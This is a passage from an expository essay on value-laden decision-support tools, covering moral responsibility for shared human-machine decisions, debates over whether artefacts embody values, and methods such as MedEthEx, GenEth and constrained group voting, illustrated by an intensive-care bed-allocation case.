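# Decision-support tools with built-in ethical values, and moral responsibility for decisions shared by humans and machines

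## What are value-carrying decision tools, and what does responsibility mean?

A decision-support tool informs or advises the person who formally makes a decision. Hospitals use such tools to predict which patients will get worse, courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and employers to sort job applications. Many of these tools carry ethical values. A hiring tool that gives most points for long experience favours different people from one that gives points for diversity, and a recruiter who follows either tool's advice will favour the same people as that tool. Engineers study how to build values into the tools, and psychologists test how people respond to the advice. Philosophers ask who is morally responsible when a person and a machine reach a decision together.

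### The last bed

In an imaginary case, an intensive-care unit has one free bed, and three patients, A, B and C, all need it. The three clinicians who must choose have a program that ranks the patients from their records, and they are free to overrule it. They agree on the medical facts but not on how to rank the patients. One thinks mainly about how likely each patient is to survive, another about how many years of life each stands to gain, and the third is uneasy about letting age count at all.

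Clinicians have disputes like this without any program. Scully, Goldberg and Sade (2025), in *Who gets the last bed in the intensive care unit*, debate a vignette in which two cancer patients need an operation soon but only one bed is free for recovery. Their medical claims are about equal. Scully would give the bed to a frail woman of 70 whose son, a surgeon, has cleared his schedule to be with her. Goldberg would give it to a man of 55 with little English and a history of delayed care. They disagree partly about the facts, since each thinks a delay would hurt their own candidate more. They also disagree about whose interests count. Scully gives some weight to the son's own patients, because a second change to his schedule might disrupt their treatment, while Goldberg calls them irrelevant. Sade, closing the debate, allows that the director of the unit might flip a coin.

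The ranking program is further from current practice than the quarrel is. Most American plans for rationing life support in a disaster use the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a simple tally of how badly a patient's organs are failing. In *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025) say they know of nobody who has used a more sophisticated model for this purpose.

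### Advising, deciding and acting

Decision-support systems date from the 1960s. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) describes their purpose as supporting human decisions, not replacing the people who make them. Examples include COMPAS, which American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending, and a system that Spanish police use to evaluate the risk of repeated gender-based violence. The US Food and Drug Administration makes a similar distinction in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To stay outside the definition of a medical device, software must, among other criteria, inform or influence the clinician's decision without replacing or directing the clinician's judgment, and it must allow the clinician to review the basis for its recommendations.

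Advising differs from deciding and from acting on someone's behalf. The hospital's software would be deciding if it assigned the bed by itself and the clinicians learned of it afterwards. A self-driving car acts on its passenger's behalf. Philosophers writing about responsibility and AI have mostly had cars and autonomous weapons in mind, but Zeiser (2024) argues in *Owning Decisions* that most AI systems in use only support a human decision, and that this raises a problem of its own. A person can formally have the final say and still do no more than approve the machine's output.

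A prescriptive tool recommends an action ("give the bed to B"), while a descriptive tool only supplies information for the decision ("B has an 80% chance of survival"). Some prescriptive tools learn from what other experts did. Zeiser discusses a breast cancer program that predicts which therapy physicians would choose for a given patient and presents that therapy as its recommendation. A descriptive tool might classify a mole as probably cancerous, leaving the doctor to decide whether to remove it, monitor it or do nothing.

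In practice, much of a tool's effect depends on how people read its output. *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* (Freyer, Mathias and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical tool that ranks every patient in a unit by the risk of getting worse over the next six hours. It recommends no treatment, and staff use it to decide whom to visit first. The tool is descriptive, but when there are three patients and one bed, tired clinicians will find it hard not to read the ranking as a recommendation.

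### What goes into a survival figure

Even a descriptive tool does not leave all the values to its user. Suppose that the program in the bed case only predicts survival and that its predictions are perfectly accurate. The figures in this table are invented.

| | A, aged 30 | B, aged 55 | C, aged 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival with the bed | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Chance of survival without it | 20% | 30% | 10% |
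| Further years of life for a survivor | 45 | 25 | 7 |
| Average years gained from the bed | 18 | 12.5 | 4.2 |
| Average years gained, counting only the next five | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

The bed raises A's chance of survival by 40 percentage points, and 40% of 45 years is 18 years; the other entries in that row are calculated the same way. A program that sorts patients by their chance of survival with the bed puts B first. If it sorts them by years gained, A comes first by a wide margin. If it counts only the next five years, C comes first, because A's later years no longer count. None of these rankings is factually wrong. Whoever picked the measure made a judgment about what an intensive-care bed is for, and clinicians who see only the final number may never notice that judgment.

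The five-year horizon is also used in practice. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), which allocates donor organs in the United Kingdom, defines a Transplant Benefit Score for liver patients. The score is a patient's estimated five-year survival after a transplant from a specific donor, minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. Patients with higher scores get earlier offers. In 2015, before the score came into use, a patient group objected that a five-year cap understates what younger patients gain. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, an article in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, quotes the objection and calls the problem obvious.

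The choice of inputs matters as well as the choice of horizon. Many American states dropped age from their rationing plans after the federal civil-rights office warned in 2020 against judging a patient's worth by age or disability. Hermsen and colleagues tested how this affects predictions, using records from 22 Midwestern hospitals. They fitted their models on one group of hospitals and checked them on another. In the second group, SOFA without age predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, and 5% did. For patients over 80, it predicted 14%, and 31% died. A unit that ranked patients by this score would therefore turn away young people who were more likely to live than the score implied. Adding age corrects most of the error, but then a patient can lose a bed because of their age, which is what the states wanted to avoid.

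SOFA's accuracy also differs by race. In the same hospitals, it predicted 13.6% mortality for Black patients, but their actual mortality was 12.0%. One likely reason is that the score treats chronic kidney disease, which is more common among Black patients, much like acute kidney failure. Adding race as an input might cancel the error, but Hermsen and colleagues reject that because the score would then openly rank one patient above another by race. They would rather fix the score.

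So a survival figure depends on decisions about which years count and whose errors are tolerable. That may or may not be enough for the tool itself to embody a value, meaning that its makers designed it to serve the value and it does so when used properly.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers use "moral responsibility" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes it from having a duty and from merely causing something. A young child can cause an accident without being morally responsible for it. Similarly, the ranking program may be one cause of a patient's death, but that alone doesn't establish whether anyone, or anything, deserves blame.

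On the usual view, a person is morally responsible for an action if she meets two conditions, control and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains that control concerns whether she was acting freely, and knowledge concerns whether she was aware of what she was doing, including its consequences and moral significance.

On an influential account by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, a person controls an action when the process that led to it was her own and was responsive to reasons, so that it could have led elsewhere had there been good reason. She need not have been able to do otherwise. Someone under hypnosis lacks this control because she would have done the same whatever reasons there were. A clinician has it if she would have gone against the tool's ranking had a strong objection turned up. A clinician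 who accepts every ranking out of habit is harder to classify, because she might not have noticed any objection at that moment, even though only habit kept her from looking for one.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how knowledge affects blame. John presses a button on a wall. It starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, it seems he is not to blame. But if there was a sign above the button and he did not bother to read it, his ignorance is his own fault, and most philosophers hold that such ignorance excuses him only partly or not at all.

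Much of the argument about advice from machines concerns clinicians in John's position. A clinician who follows the ranking has control, since she can overrule the program. But if she doesn't know that the ranking stops at five years, she lacks knowledge that bears on the choice. Whether her ignorance excuses her depends on whether she ought to have found out, which depends on whether she could have. She could have if the training manual mentions the limit, which would be like the sign above the button, but not if only the developers know about it.

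Philosophers also disagree about whether a person must have the relevant belief consciously in mind when she acts. Some think stored knowledge is enough, since otherwise a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food would escape blame. If conscious belief is required, a clinician who learned about the five-year horizon last spring but did not think of it on the night has at least some excuse.

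### Who is to blame, who can justify it, and whose decision was it?

Even when both conditions are clear, "she is responsible" can mean several things. In 1996 the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished accountability from attributability. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Shoemaker (2011) argued that a full theory also needs answerability.

Kozlovski explains the three with one story. Herbert is a human-resources executive with the final word on hiring. He turns down an applicant called April, she complains of ethnic discrimination, and a panel concludes that Herbert was responsible. The panel might mean any of the following:

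- Accountability: Herbert is a fair target of blame or sanction. He knew what he was doing, had control over it and has no excuse. The question here is who is to blame.
- Answerability: Herbert is the person from whom April can demand an explanation and a justification, because he ran the interviews and ranked the candidates. The question is who can justify the decision.
- Attributability: the decision was Herbert's own, in that it expressed his value judgments and so shows something about what he stands for. The question is whose decision it was.

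The conditions of control and knowledge matter most for accountability. Watson's reason was that blame and sanctions are burdens, and it can be unfair to impose them on someone even when the action clearly expresses that person's values.

With Herbert, all three questions have the same answer, but in the bed case the answers may differ. Suppose the senior clinician signs off on a ranking that puts C first, without having found out that the program counts only five years. C gets the bed and A dies. The clinician may well be to blame for relying on a ranking she had not troubled to understand. But she cannot justify the choice. She can report that C ranked first, but only the people who built the program can give reasons for counting only five years. She signed off on the decision, but the judgment behind it, that long-term survival should not count, was never hers, and she might have rejected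 it had she seen it. Zeiser describes the same split in general terms: a person who relies on an opaque system may deserve blame for negligence while being unable to explain what she decided.

Not everyone accepts that there are three kinds of responsibility. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker under the same main title, argues that answerability is the only kind. On this view, accountability is answerability in cases where someone has violated a moral obligation to others, and attributability without answerability is not responsibility at all. Writers also use the terms differently. Shoemaker ties attributability to a person's character and answerability to her judgments, whereas Zeiser, writing about decision tools, uses attributability for the value judgments that a decision reflects. However philosophers settle these disputes, A's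 family in the bed case could ask the hospital all three questions and get three different answers.

Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or owes a justification, while legal responsibility concerns who must pay or face a penalty under local law. Legal responsibility does not always depend on blame. Freyer and colleagues distinguish product liability, which falls on manufacturers, from fault-based liability, which can fall on clinicians, hospitals or manufacturers whose negligence injures a patient.

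### Two open questions

The three clinicians' decisions with the program should be compared with those they would make without it, not with ideal ones. Without it they would still apply values, and would not always state them. *Age and grit in prioritising intensive care*, a study of older Covid patients in Sweden, examined the records of 239 patients with a documented decision about intensive care. Only 56% of the decisions were explicitly justified. Clinicians cited medical benefit, frailty, age and a patient's "grit", but in the statistical analysis being 80 or older was the only factor significantly linked to not being admitted.

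Clinicians who share a decision with a program might remain as responsible for it as if they had decided alone. Or part of the responsibility might pass to the program's builders, to the program itself, or to nobody.

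## Can a tool embody a value?

In the bed case, a program that counts only the next five years of life puts C first, whoever runs it. On one view, the program itself contains a value judgment. On another, only people have values, and the program is a means they use well or badly. A hospital that wants to know what values it is buying would examine the program if the first view is right, and the people who use it if the second is.

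### The case for neutrality

According to the neutrality thesis, a tool is good or bad only through its use. The same knife can peel an orange for a starving person or kill an innocent one. Most philosophers of technology now reject the thesis. Its fullest defence is Joseph Pitt's chapter in Kroes and Verbeek's 2014 collection, *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*. Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which moves them to act. Tools endorse nothing, so the definition alone comes close to settling whether they can embody values. Pitt recognises this and adds further arguments.

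One objection to the idea that tools embody values is that nobody can find the values in the object. According to a well-known story, which historians dispute, the planner Robert Moses built low overpasses on Long Island so that buses, and the poorer and mostly Black New Yorkers who relied on them, could not reach the beaches. Pitt asks where the prejudice appears on the drawings. They give the height of the overpass and the depth of the roadbed, and nothing on them shows that the height expresses a value while the depth is only engineering.

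Pitt's better argument is that a product contains too many values to tell apart. Many people make decisions between idea and sale, and every decision involves values. In the bed program, an engineer might have wanted the five-year horizon because long-term data were patchy, a manager because it was quick to build, and a medical adviser because she worried about older patients. Calling any one of these "the program's value" looks arbitrary. Pitt also suspects that people deny neutrality in order to blame machines for what they did themselves. When a car's brakes fail, he blames the owner who skipped the inspection or whoever made or fitted the brakes badly.

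Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, replies by defining a value differently, as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. A program that ranks patients contains such a basis almost literally, whatever mix of motives led its makers to include it. Miller also proposes that an artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, it needs certain features to perform that function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. High bars between the seats of a city bench, which stop homeless people from sleeping there, seem to meet these conditions. The five-year horizon is a harder case, because the program's makers could justify it by saying that longer forecasts are unreliable.

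Pitt argues that even if tools do contain values, this is trivial, since all human decisions involve values. Miller answers that values in objects last. A hospital could go on using the five-year horizon long after everyone who chose it had left or changed their mind. The neutrality thesis, too, gives people excuses to avoid blame. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, presented himself at Nuremberg as a man who had dealt only with technical matters.

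### Intended, embodied and realised values

The most developed account of how a tool can carry a value comes from van de Poel and Kroes (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, a chapter of the same collection. They argue only that a tool's designed properties can sometimes give it a value that matters for its own sake, such as safety. They agree with the other side that a knife is useful for cutting and that a physical object's value depends on its relation to people.

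On one account, if an object has a value, people have reasons to respond to it positively, and those reasons must come from the object itself. Someone who has promised to give away a vase has a reason to protect it, but that reason comes from the promise rather than from any quality of the vase. With a sea dike, the reasons do come from the object. Its function is to stop floods and its designers work to safety standards, so it is hard to describe what a dike is for without mentioning safety. A bread knife may contribute to someone's health, but it was not designed for that purpose.

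Van de Poel and Kroes then distinguish three things:

- The intended value is the one that the designers want to build in and hope to see in practice.
- The embodied value is one that the tool's designed properties have the potential to achieve or contribute to, in appropriate circumstances, because the designers designed the tool for it.
- The realised value is the one that actual use brings about.

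A tool does not embody a value just because its makers intended it to. A pacemaker designed to save lives, but so badly that it would probably kill, does not embody the value of saving lives. Effects are not enough either. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing. A tool can also embody a value without ever promoting it in use. A speed bump embodies traffic safety even if someone puts it on a racing track to test the drivers' skill.

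Van de Poel and Kroes suggest identifying the value a tool embodies by looking at what happens when people use it properly, meaning as its designers planned. They note that designers could exploit this test by prescribing a way of using the tool so unrealistic that nobody would follow it.

### A fair tool with unfair results

Suppose a company builds a hiring tool to treat applicants fairly, but its shortlists turn out unfair. The tool might not embody fairness, or it might embody fairness but fail to achieve it in practice. We can't tell which from the shortlists alone.

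| What happens | Is fairness intended? | Embodied? | Realised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scores are fair, but recruiters ignore them for applicants they dislike | Yes | Yes | No |
| The scores are unfair even when recruiters follow the instructions | Yes | No | No |
| The scores are fair until the tool learns the recruiters' bias from their choices | Yes | Only at first | Only at first |

The company can retrain recruiters who misuse a fair tool, but if the scores themselves are unfair, the developers have to change the tool.

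Real cases are less clear-cut. *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2024) discusses an experiment in which Lambrecht and Tucker ran a deliberately gender-neutral advertisement for science and engineering jobs through a social network's advertising system. Whenever a user loads a page, an automatic auction chooses which advertisement to show, taking into account the bids and the chance of a click. Sellers of consumer goods compete hard to reach young women, which makes advertising to women more expensive, and fewer women than men saw the job advertisement.

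Nobody misused the system. If competition from other advertisers is a normal circumstance, the system never had the potential to reach men and women equally, so it did not embody equal reach. But someone who treats the auction as an outside circumstance could say that the advertisement embodied fairness and the market prevented it from being realised. The three-way distinction does not settle this until somebody decides where the tool ends and which circumstances are appropriate. Makers have an interest in making these decisions in their tool's favour. The sensible standard is the conditions in which people will actually use the tool, which in an intensive-care unit include tired clinicians at night.

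On this account the advertising system does not embody unfairness either, because nobody designed it to be unfair. Van de Poel accepts this, but argues that when a harm keeps recurring, the makers acquire a duty to redesign the tool. Until they redesign it, the tool lacks a good value that it ought to have, which for van de Poel is different from embodying a bad one.

### Systems that change after release

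In 2020 van de Poel extended the account from single artefacts to AI systems. He starts from the idea, also used in his *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (2023), that technology normally works as part of a system of artefacts, people, and institutions, meaning the social rules that people follow. AI systems also include artificial agents, which are programs or robots that act with some autonomy and adapt to their surroundings, and technical norms, which are rules in code that govern those agents. In a hospital, the components might be the monitors, the clinicians, a policy that two clinicians must review every ranking, a program that updates its predictions from new cases, and a coded rule that stops that program from using race.

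All of these can embody values except the clinicians, because nobody designed them. People instead have values and can build them into things. The system as a whole embodies a value if it serves that value when people and programs follow the rules, and does so because of components that someone designed for the purpose. Not every component has to embody the value, so a hospital could make its system fairer by changing the review policy and leaving the software as it is.

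Some philosophers call such machines moral agents. Van de Poel does not, because he thinks moral agency requires consciousness, free will and intentions, whereas software's behaviour has only causes. His other reason is moral, since designers who want to respect human autonomy need a theory that distinguishes it from the "autonomy" of a machine. So a program can embody fairness in roughly the way a dike embodies safety, and whether it could also bear responsibility is a separate dispute.

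Unlike a dike, an artificial agent may contain explicit representations of values. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* reports that, in text-based games, agents with a computational model of morality behaved more ethically than agents without one. This is good evidence that designers can build in something that changes an agent's behaviour. It would not convince Pitt that the agent embodies values, because he could say that the values are still the designers' own.

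Unlike a dike, a system that adapts can change so much that, under normal circumstances, it no longer serves a value it once embodied. Van de Poel says that such a system "disembodies" the value. A hospital that tested such a program for fairness before buying it would then know little about how fair it was a year later. Van de Poel therefore wants people to monitor these systems for as long as they are in use and to keep earlier versions to return to. He also proposes "meta-values", such as transparency and reversibility, for the way a system develops. He doubts that giving the system moral reasoning would solve the problem, because added complexity tends to bring more unintended consequences.

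### What a tool makes easy

The philosopher Michael Klenk objects to making a tool's values depend on its designers' intentions. Nobody can observe an intention, and a feature seldom reveals the intention behind it. The five-year horizon could equally have come from concern for the old, a shortage of data, or haste. Design records may help, but if a second company copied the program exactly for reasons of its own, two identical programs would embody different values. Klenk also objects that past intentions never change, so on this view a tool could not take on a new value when people find new uses for it.

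These objections are serious but not decisive. Designers' intentions are sometimes on record. Miller mentions a game for teaching girls to program whose design documents name autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. Van de Poel counts users as redesigners if they work out a new way to use a tool and pass it on to others.

Klenk's own account relies on affordances, which are the possibilities for action that an object offers to particular people. For example, a chair lets someone of the right height sit. A tool embodies a positive value if it gives certain people, in certain conditions, an ability that there is reason to welcome, and a negative value if there is reason to oppose that ability. An assault rifle embodies a negative value because it makes killing easy, whatever its designer intended.

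One objection is that almost anything affords almost everything, since someone with enough patience could kill with a spoon. Klenk responds by asking how many people gain the ability, how likely they are to succeed if they try, and how normal the circumstances are. He offers no general definition of "normal" and relies on people's practical interests to determine what counts.

On Klenk's approach, the values the bed program embodies depend on what clinicians can easily do with it. If the screen sorts patients by five-year benefit, and sorting them by lifetime benefit would take a calculation by hand, the program favours short-term benefit regardless of what anyone intended. An unfair hiring tool would embody a negative value, whereas on van de Poel's account it would only lack a positive one. Klenk's approach is more useful than van de Poel's to a hospital or employer choosing a tool, but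 less useful to someone investigating the makers, because it doesn't distinguish malice from carelessness.

Johnson and Verdicchio reply that an affordance cannot be embedded in an object because it depends on the user as much as on the object. Klenk reasonably answers that a disposition can belong to a thing even when nobody triggers it. Johnson and Verdicchio's other objection, that attention to users can leave out everyone else the tool affects, is harder to answer. In the bed case, the people left out are the patients.

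### Values that people and tools produce together

Johnson and Verdicchio reject the idea of embedding values because they think it treats values as fixed things that an engineer can insert. They argue that values are what people consider important, and that their meaning changes over time. Respect for persons, for example, had no connection with medicine until the 1970s, when people began to think it required informed consent. Johnson and Verdicchio also argue that code means nothing by itself. A 0 or a 1 can stand for a person's gender only because people agree that it does, and bias appears only when the program runs and people interpret the results.

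They adopt the co-production view, which holds that technology and social values shape each other. Their example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter to learn from its users. Internet trolls taught it racist and sexist language, and Microsoft shut it down in less than a day. Racism in society shaped Tay, which in turn gave people a new kind of thing to call racist.

They illustrate their objection to van de Poel with Iron Dome, Israel's missile-defence system. Suppose that it embodies the value of protecting Israeli lives, and that Hamas then finds a tactic that gets past it. They ask whether the system has lost that value, even though nobody has changed its code. Van de Poel's answer again depends on which circumstances count. He can say that the system still embodies protection but fails to realise it, or, if the new tactic has become normal, that it no longer embodies protection.

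Their suspicion that van de Poel looks for values in the code is not quite fair, because his account of AI systems includes people and institutions. They are more persuasive about disagreement over values. The three clinicians could agree on every fact about the ranking program and still dispute whether a five-year horizon is fair. But if values are simply what people consider important, it is hard to explain how a whole hospital could be wrong to think its program is fair.

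### A language model with values nobody chose

Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text, most of which nobody selected for its values. Developers then train the models further towards the behaviour they want. *Research: Do LLMs Have Values?* (Loewen-Colón, Heblich and Birkenbach, 2025) used a questionnaire about human values to compare models including ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini. The models generally favoured universalism and concern for others, but they differed on benevolence, self-direction and following rules. An adviser built on one of them could lean towards following rules because of the training text, not because the developer decided that it should.

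For van de Poel and Kroes, a leaning that the developer did not intend is not an embodied value, however often it appears in the model's advice. Van de Poel similarly says that artificial agents that learn values from their surroundings start with no embodied values and can pick up bad ones as well as good ones. If the developer discovered the leaning and kept it, it would arguably become part of the design. Applying this account means comparing the developer's stated aims with the model's behaviour in recommended use. That could easily miss a leaning nobody thought to mention, which is a large gap because these models learn so much from unselected text.

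Miller's work suggests a way to narrow the gap, because unintended results can reveal what makers took for granted. In a widely watched video, an HP camera followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Perhaps nobody at HP wanted that, but it suggests whose faces the makers had in mind. Similarly, a leaning still present at release shows at least what the developer did not test for or did not mind.

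On the affordance account, the model's leaning matters if it makes rule-bound decisions easier for ordinary users, regardless of where the leaning came from. Direct evidence of this would come from real conversations and what people do after them, while answers to a questionnaire are only indirect evidence. But the same model can write a good argument for breaking a rule if a user asks for one, so the leaning's effect depends heavily on what people normally ask.

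The co-production view fits this case best because it doesn't require anyone to have inserted the values. Many writers, the developer's trainers and the users all contributed to the values, and people who read the replies decide whether to call those replies principled or rigid. The view is also the least definite about where to look for the values. A hospital that applied it would examine the training text and the developer's choices, watch how clinicians used the advice, and ask patients whether the resulting decisions seemed fair.

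## How are ethical values built into a tool?

A language model can pick up values that nobody chose. When developers do choose a value, they have to turn a word such as "fairness" into something a computer can work with. Noriega and Plaza, in *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values*, describe three stages: choosing the values, embedding them in the system, and assessing whether the system serves them. Their example is a city's water policy. Sustainability is hard to measure directly, so the city might set a target for average water use per person and subsidise water-saving devices to reach it. That target is easy to check, but the city could also meet it by making water too expensive for poor families, so it would need a separate measure for fairness if it cared about that too.

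Developers can put a value into the program itself or into the rules by which people and programs decide together. They have mostly used four methods.

| Method | Input | Procedure | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from ethicists' cases | Cases with an agreed answer, scored on several duties | A program searches for a principle that fits all the cases | An explicit principle | Too few cases, or no agreement among ethicists |
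| Constraining a group's choice | People's rankings and an ethical rule | The system combines the rankings and applies the rule as a vote, a penalty or a veto | One choice for the group | The result depends on a setting that the group never discussed |
| Learning from pairwise choices | Many choices between two options | A statistical model estimates what each feature is worth | A score for every option | People do not decide by fixed weights |
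| Training on written principles | A document describing good behaviour | The developer trains a language model to answer accordingly | Advice on almost any question | The answers may depart from the document, and it is hard to tell why |

### Learning from ethicists' cases

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson began with the moral theory that looks easiest to compute. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called JEREMY, which follows Jeremy Bentham's idea that the right action is the one that produces the most net pleasure. The user estimates how pleasant or unpleasant an action would be for each person it affects, from 2 to −2, and how likely that is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). JEREMY multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the results and recommends the action with the highest total. Most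 ethicists reject the theory because it can permit killing one person to save five.

The Andersons then turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that a stronger duty can override any of them. Ross left people to decide by intuition which duty is stronger in a given case, so they can easily rationalise whatever they already wanted to do. To solve this, the Andersons collected cases on which ethicists agree and had a program work out a principle from them.

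Their medical adviser, MedEthEx, handles a single dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended and the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action gets a score from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction) for each of three duties: preventing harm, improving the patient's quality of life, and respecting the patient's autonomy. The scales allow 18 cases, and the ethicists' answers to only four were enough for MedEthEx to learn a principle that covered the rest. In one of the four, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. According to Anderson and colleagues, the correct answer is to accept his decision, since it is fully autonomous.

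Anderson and colleagues reject the simpler method of giving each duty a weight and adding up the weighted scores, because fixed weights cannot express how the duties relate to each other. Leaving aside quality of life, the problem can be shown by comparing the man who refuses the antibiotic with an invented patient who refuses treatment out of irrational fear and would suffer a lesser harm.

| | Preventing harm | Respecting autonomy |
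|---|---|---|
| Religious patient: accept the refusal | −2 | +2 |
| Religious patient: try again | +2 | −1 |
| Frightened patient: accept the refusal | −1 | +1 |
| Frightened patient: try again | +1 | −1 |

Suppose ethicists want the worker to accept the religious patient's refusal but to try again with the frightened patient. For the religious patient, accepting is 3 points better on autonomy and 4 points worse on harm, so autonomy must weigh at least a third more than harm. For the frightened patient, trying again is 2 points better on harm and 2 points worse on autonomy, so autonomy must weigh less than harm, and no pair of weights can meet both conditions.

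A principle made of minimum differences can give both. It might prefer an action that is at least 3 points better on autonomy, or one that is at least 1 point better on harm and no more than 2 points worse on autonomy. A later program works with principles of this form. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe how it builds them through a dialogue with an ethicist:

1. The ethicist enters a case with two possible actions, names the ethically relevant features, scores both actions and states which is right.
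2. The program subtracts the wrong action's scores from the right action's. The result is a positive case, which the principle must accept. Subtracting the other way round gives a negative case, which it must reject.
3. The program starts with a principle so general that it accepts everything, and raises the minimum differences until it rejects every negative case.
4. If that also shuts out a positive case, the program adds an alternative clause to let the case back in.

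An example is a car that can take control from its driver. In one case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane on a clear road, and the ethicist decides that the car should take over. Taking over scores 2 points higher on staying in lane and 2 points lower on the driver's autonomy. After four such cases, the principle has three clauses. One allows any action that is better at staying in lane, another allows any that is better at preventing a collision, and the last sets minimums for staying in lane, autonomy and preventing harm to people.

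Four cases are not enough to produce a consistent principle. If a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, the car might, on taking control, steer back and hit her. Taking control is better for staying in lane, but leaving the driver in control is better for preventing a collision, so the principle ranks each action above the other. The program would correct this once an ethicist entered the case, but someone has to think of the case first. In a test of the principles the program had produced, ethicists agreed with its judgment on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%.

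The main advantage of this method is that people can inspect the result, tracing a recommendation to a clause and the clause to the cases behind it. The program also detects when two cases have identical scores but opposite answers. The ethicist must then either name a feature that distinguishes them or score the existing features on a finer scale.

But people make many of the moral judgments before the program runs. Someone has to decide whether a frightened patient's refusal is "fully autonomous", and that decision may determine what the program recommends. The method also requires agreement. Anderson and Anderson think machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree, which would exclude the decision about the intensive-care bed. They suggest that the program can still show whether people disagree about which features are relevant, how strongly each is present or how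 much weight each should have. The three clinicians might find that more useful than a recommendation.

MedEthEx remained an early prototype. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* describes a later project with a wider aim. The project starts from the principles of biomedical ethics that MedEthEx used and adds justice. It models a medical case as a fuzzy cognitive map, a network whose nodes represent features of the case and whose links represent causal influences between them.

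### Constraining a group's choice

When several people decide together, a system can combine their rankings by a voting rule, but the group can vote for something unethical. In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) ask how such a system should take ethical principles into account. The system could treat the principles as the preferences of one more "dummy" member of the group, or give them a different status.

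In the bed case, suppose that two of the three clinicians rank the patients A, B, C and the third ranks them A, C, B. The program ranks them B, C, A, because choosing A would break a fairness rule the hospital has adopted. A patient gets 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each third.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians: A, B, C | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| One clinician: A, C, B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
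| Program: B, C, A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 2 |

If the fairness rule counts only as the program's vote, A wins by 6 points to 4, because the clinicians all put A first and the program's one vote cannot outweigh theirs.

If the system also takes points off A for breaking the rule, B wins once the penalty exceeds 2. The rule then affects the result twice, through the program's vote and through the penalty. If the penalty replaces the vote, the totals before the penalty are A 6, B 2 and C 1, and the penalty has to exceed 4 for B to win.

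If the rule is a veto, it eliminates A. B then beats C by 3 to 1, since two clinicians and the program rank B higher.

So the same rankings and the same rule can give the bed to either A or B, depending on whether the rule is built in as a vote, a penalty or a veto. If a software engineer made that choice, the clinicians may never have discussed it. The size of a penalty is especially hard to discuss, because a point has no moral meaning of its own. A penalty's effect also depends on the size of the group. A penalty of 3 points changes the result with three clinicians, but with six who split in the same proportions, A leads by 12 points to 6 and the same penalty changes nothing.

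Computer scientists call a veto a hard constraint and a penalty a soft one. A hard constraint is either satisfied or violated, while a soft constraint can be satisfied to different degrees. Greene and colleagues propose using both. Hard constraints would state the basic ethical laws, and constraints with different priorities, some applying only in certain contexts, would cover the rest of common-sense morality. When the consequences are uncertain, the system could limit the probability of breaking a law instead of having to be certain that it won't break one. Greene and colleagues offer this as a research programme and did not test a working system.

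They also recognise that following a rule sometimes leads to an unacceptable result, and that sometimes the rules do not cover the situation at all. A veto makes the first problem worse, because a system with only hard constraints cannot recommend anyone if giving the bed to any of the three patients would break a rule. Aristotle thought that a good judge needs equity, the ability to correct or supplement the law in such cases. Greene and colleagues would like to build something similar into machines, but do not yet know how.

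*Ethical Principles for Reasoning about Value Preferences (2023)* suggests that applying ethical principles could make combining the preferences of people with different values fairer. *Ethical Decision Making in Multi Agent Systems (2025)* argues that a system built on explicit principles can justify its decisions by citing the reasons for those principles. It adds that people's preferences do not establish what ought to happen. This is a good reason to give a fairness rule more than one vote among four, but it does not determine how much more weight a hospital should give the rule.

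### Learning from people's choices

Another approach is to ask many people to choose between two options and estimate from their answers how much weight they give each feature. The best-known examples concern kidney exchanges, in which patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, but several sets often allow the same number, so it needs a way to choose among them.

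In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) had the algorithm break ties according to the public's views. They first asked 100 people recruited online which patient attributes a kidney policy should and should not consider. Age came first, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, though the instructions had given it as an example. Health-related behaviour, such as drinking, and general health came next. Having dependants got only 18 mentions in favour, and the researchers left it out.

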